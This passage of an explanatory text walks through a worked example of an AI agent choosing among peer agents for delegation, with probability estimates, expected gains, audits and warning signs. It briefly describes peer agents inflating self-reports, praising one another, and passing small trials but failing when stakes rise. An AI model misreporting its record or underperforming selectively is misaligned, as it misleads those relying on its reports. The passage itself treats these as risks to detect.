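3. **Add reports, with a limit.** A ignores what candidates report about themselves and one another, as misreport-proof scores do, so D's forty successes do not count. If X praises D, A counts this as one success at most, which raises D's estimate to 0.67.
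4. **Compare the expected gains.** They are 6 for C, 5 for B, 3.3 for D and 3 for doing the task itself.
5. **Pay for more evidence only if it could change the choice and repay its cost.** With one task to delegate, trials of D cannot pay for themselves. Comparing answers from B and C would add 0.55 and cost 1.
6. **Limit what the delegate can damage.** A gives C only the documents it needs and holds back payment for a time. It also delays any step that it could not undo, such as buying a ticket. Tomašev and colleagues recommend reassigning a failed task automatically only if its effects are reversible, and otherwise stopping or asking a human when the stakes are high.
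7. **Record the outcome.** A counts failures as well as successes and thoroughly checks a random share of results, including some that look fine.

A chooses C because its thirteen tasks are too few to show that B is better. If A expects many more tasks, it should also set some aside for exploration.

If a failure loses A 30, the threshold rises to 0.825. None of the three reaches it, so A would normally do the task itself. But if B and C fail independently, accepting an answer only when they agree is worth 0.60 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 + 0.35 × 3 = 5.55, or 4.55 after subtracting 1 for the second answer. If B fails whenever C does, the same method is worth only 1.65 even before that subtraction, and A should keep the task. At these stakes, A needs good reason to believe that B and C do not share a model.

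### Signs that the procedure is failing

A can look for several warning signs in its own records:

- Work concentrates on peers with strong claims and weak results. If D gets half the tasks and succeeds in 40% of them, reports are still outweighing A's own evidence.
- Delegates do worse than A predicted. If A's estimates average 0.80, 12 or fewer successes in 20 tasks should happen only about 3% of the time. A small shortfall is normal, because the peer with the highest estimate is often one that A has overestimated.
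- Delegated tasks earn A less than 3 on average, so it would have done better to keep them.
- A peer passes its trials and small tasks but fails when the stakes rise.
- Audits never find anything. D may be honest, or the checks may be too weak, so A should test them on results that it knows are wrong.
- B and C fail together much more often than the 5% that A expected.
- No newcomer ever gets a task.
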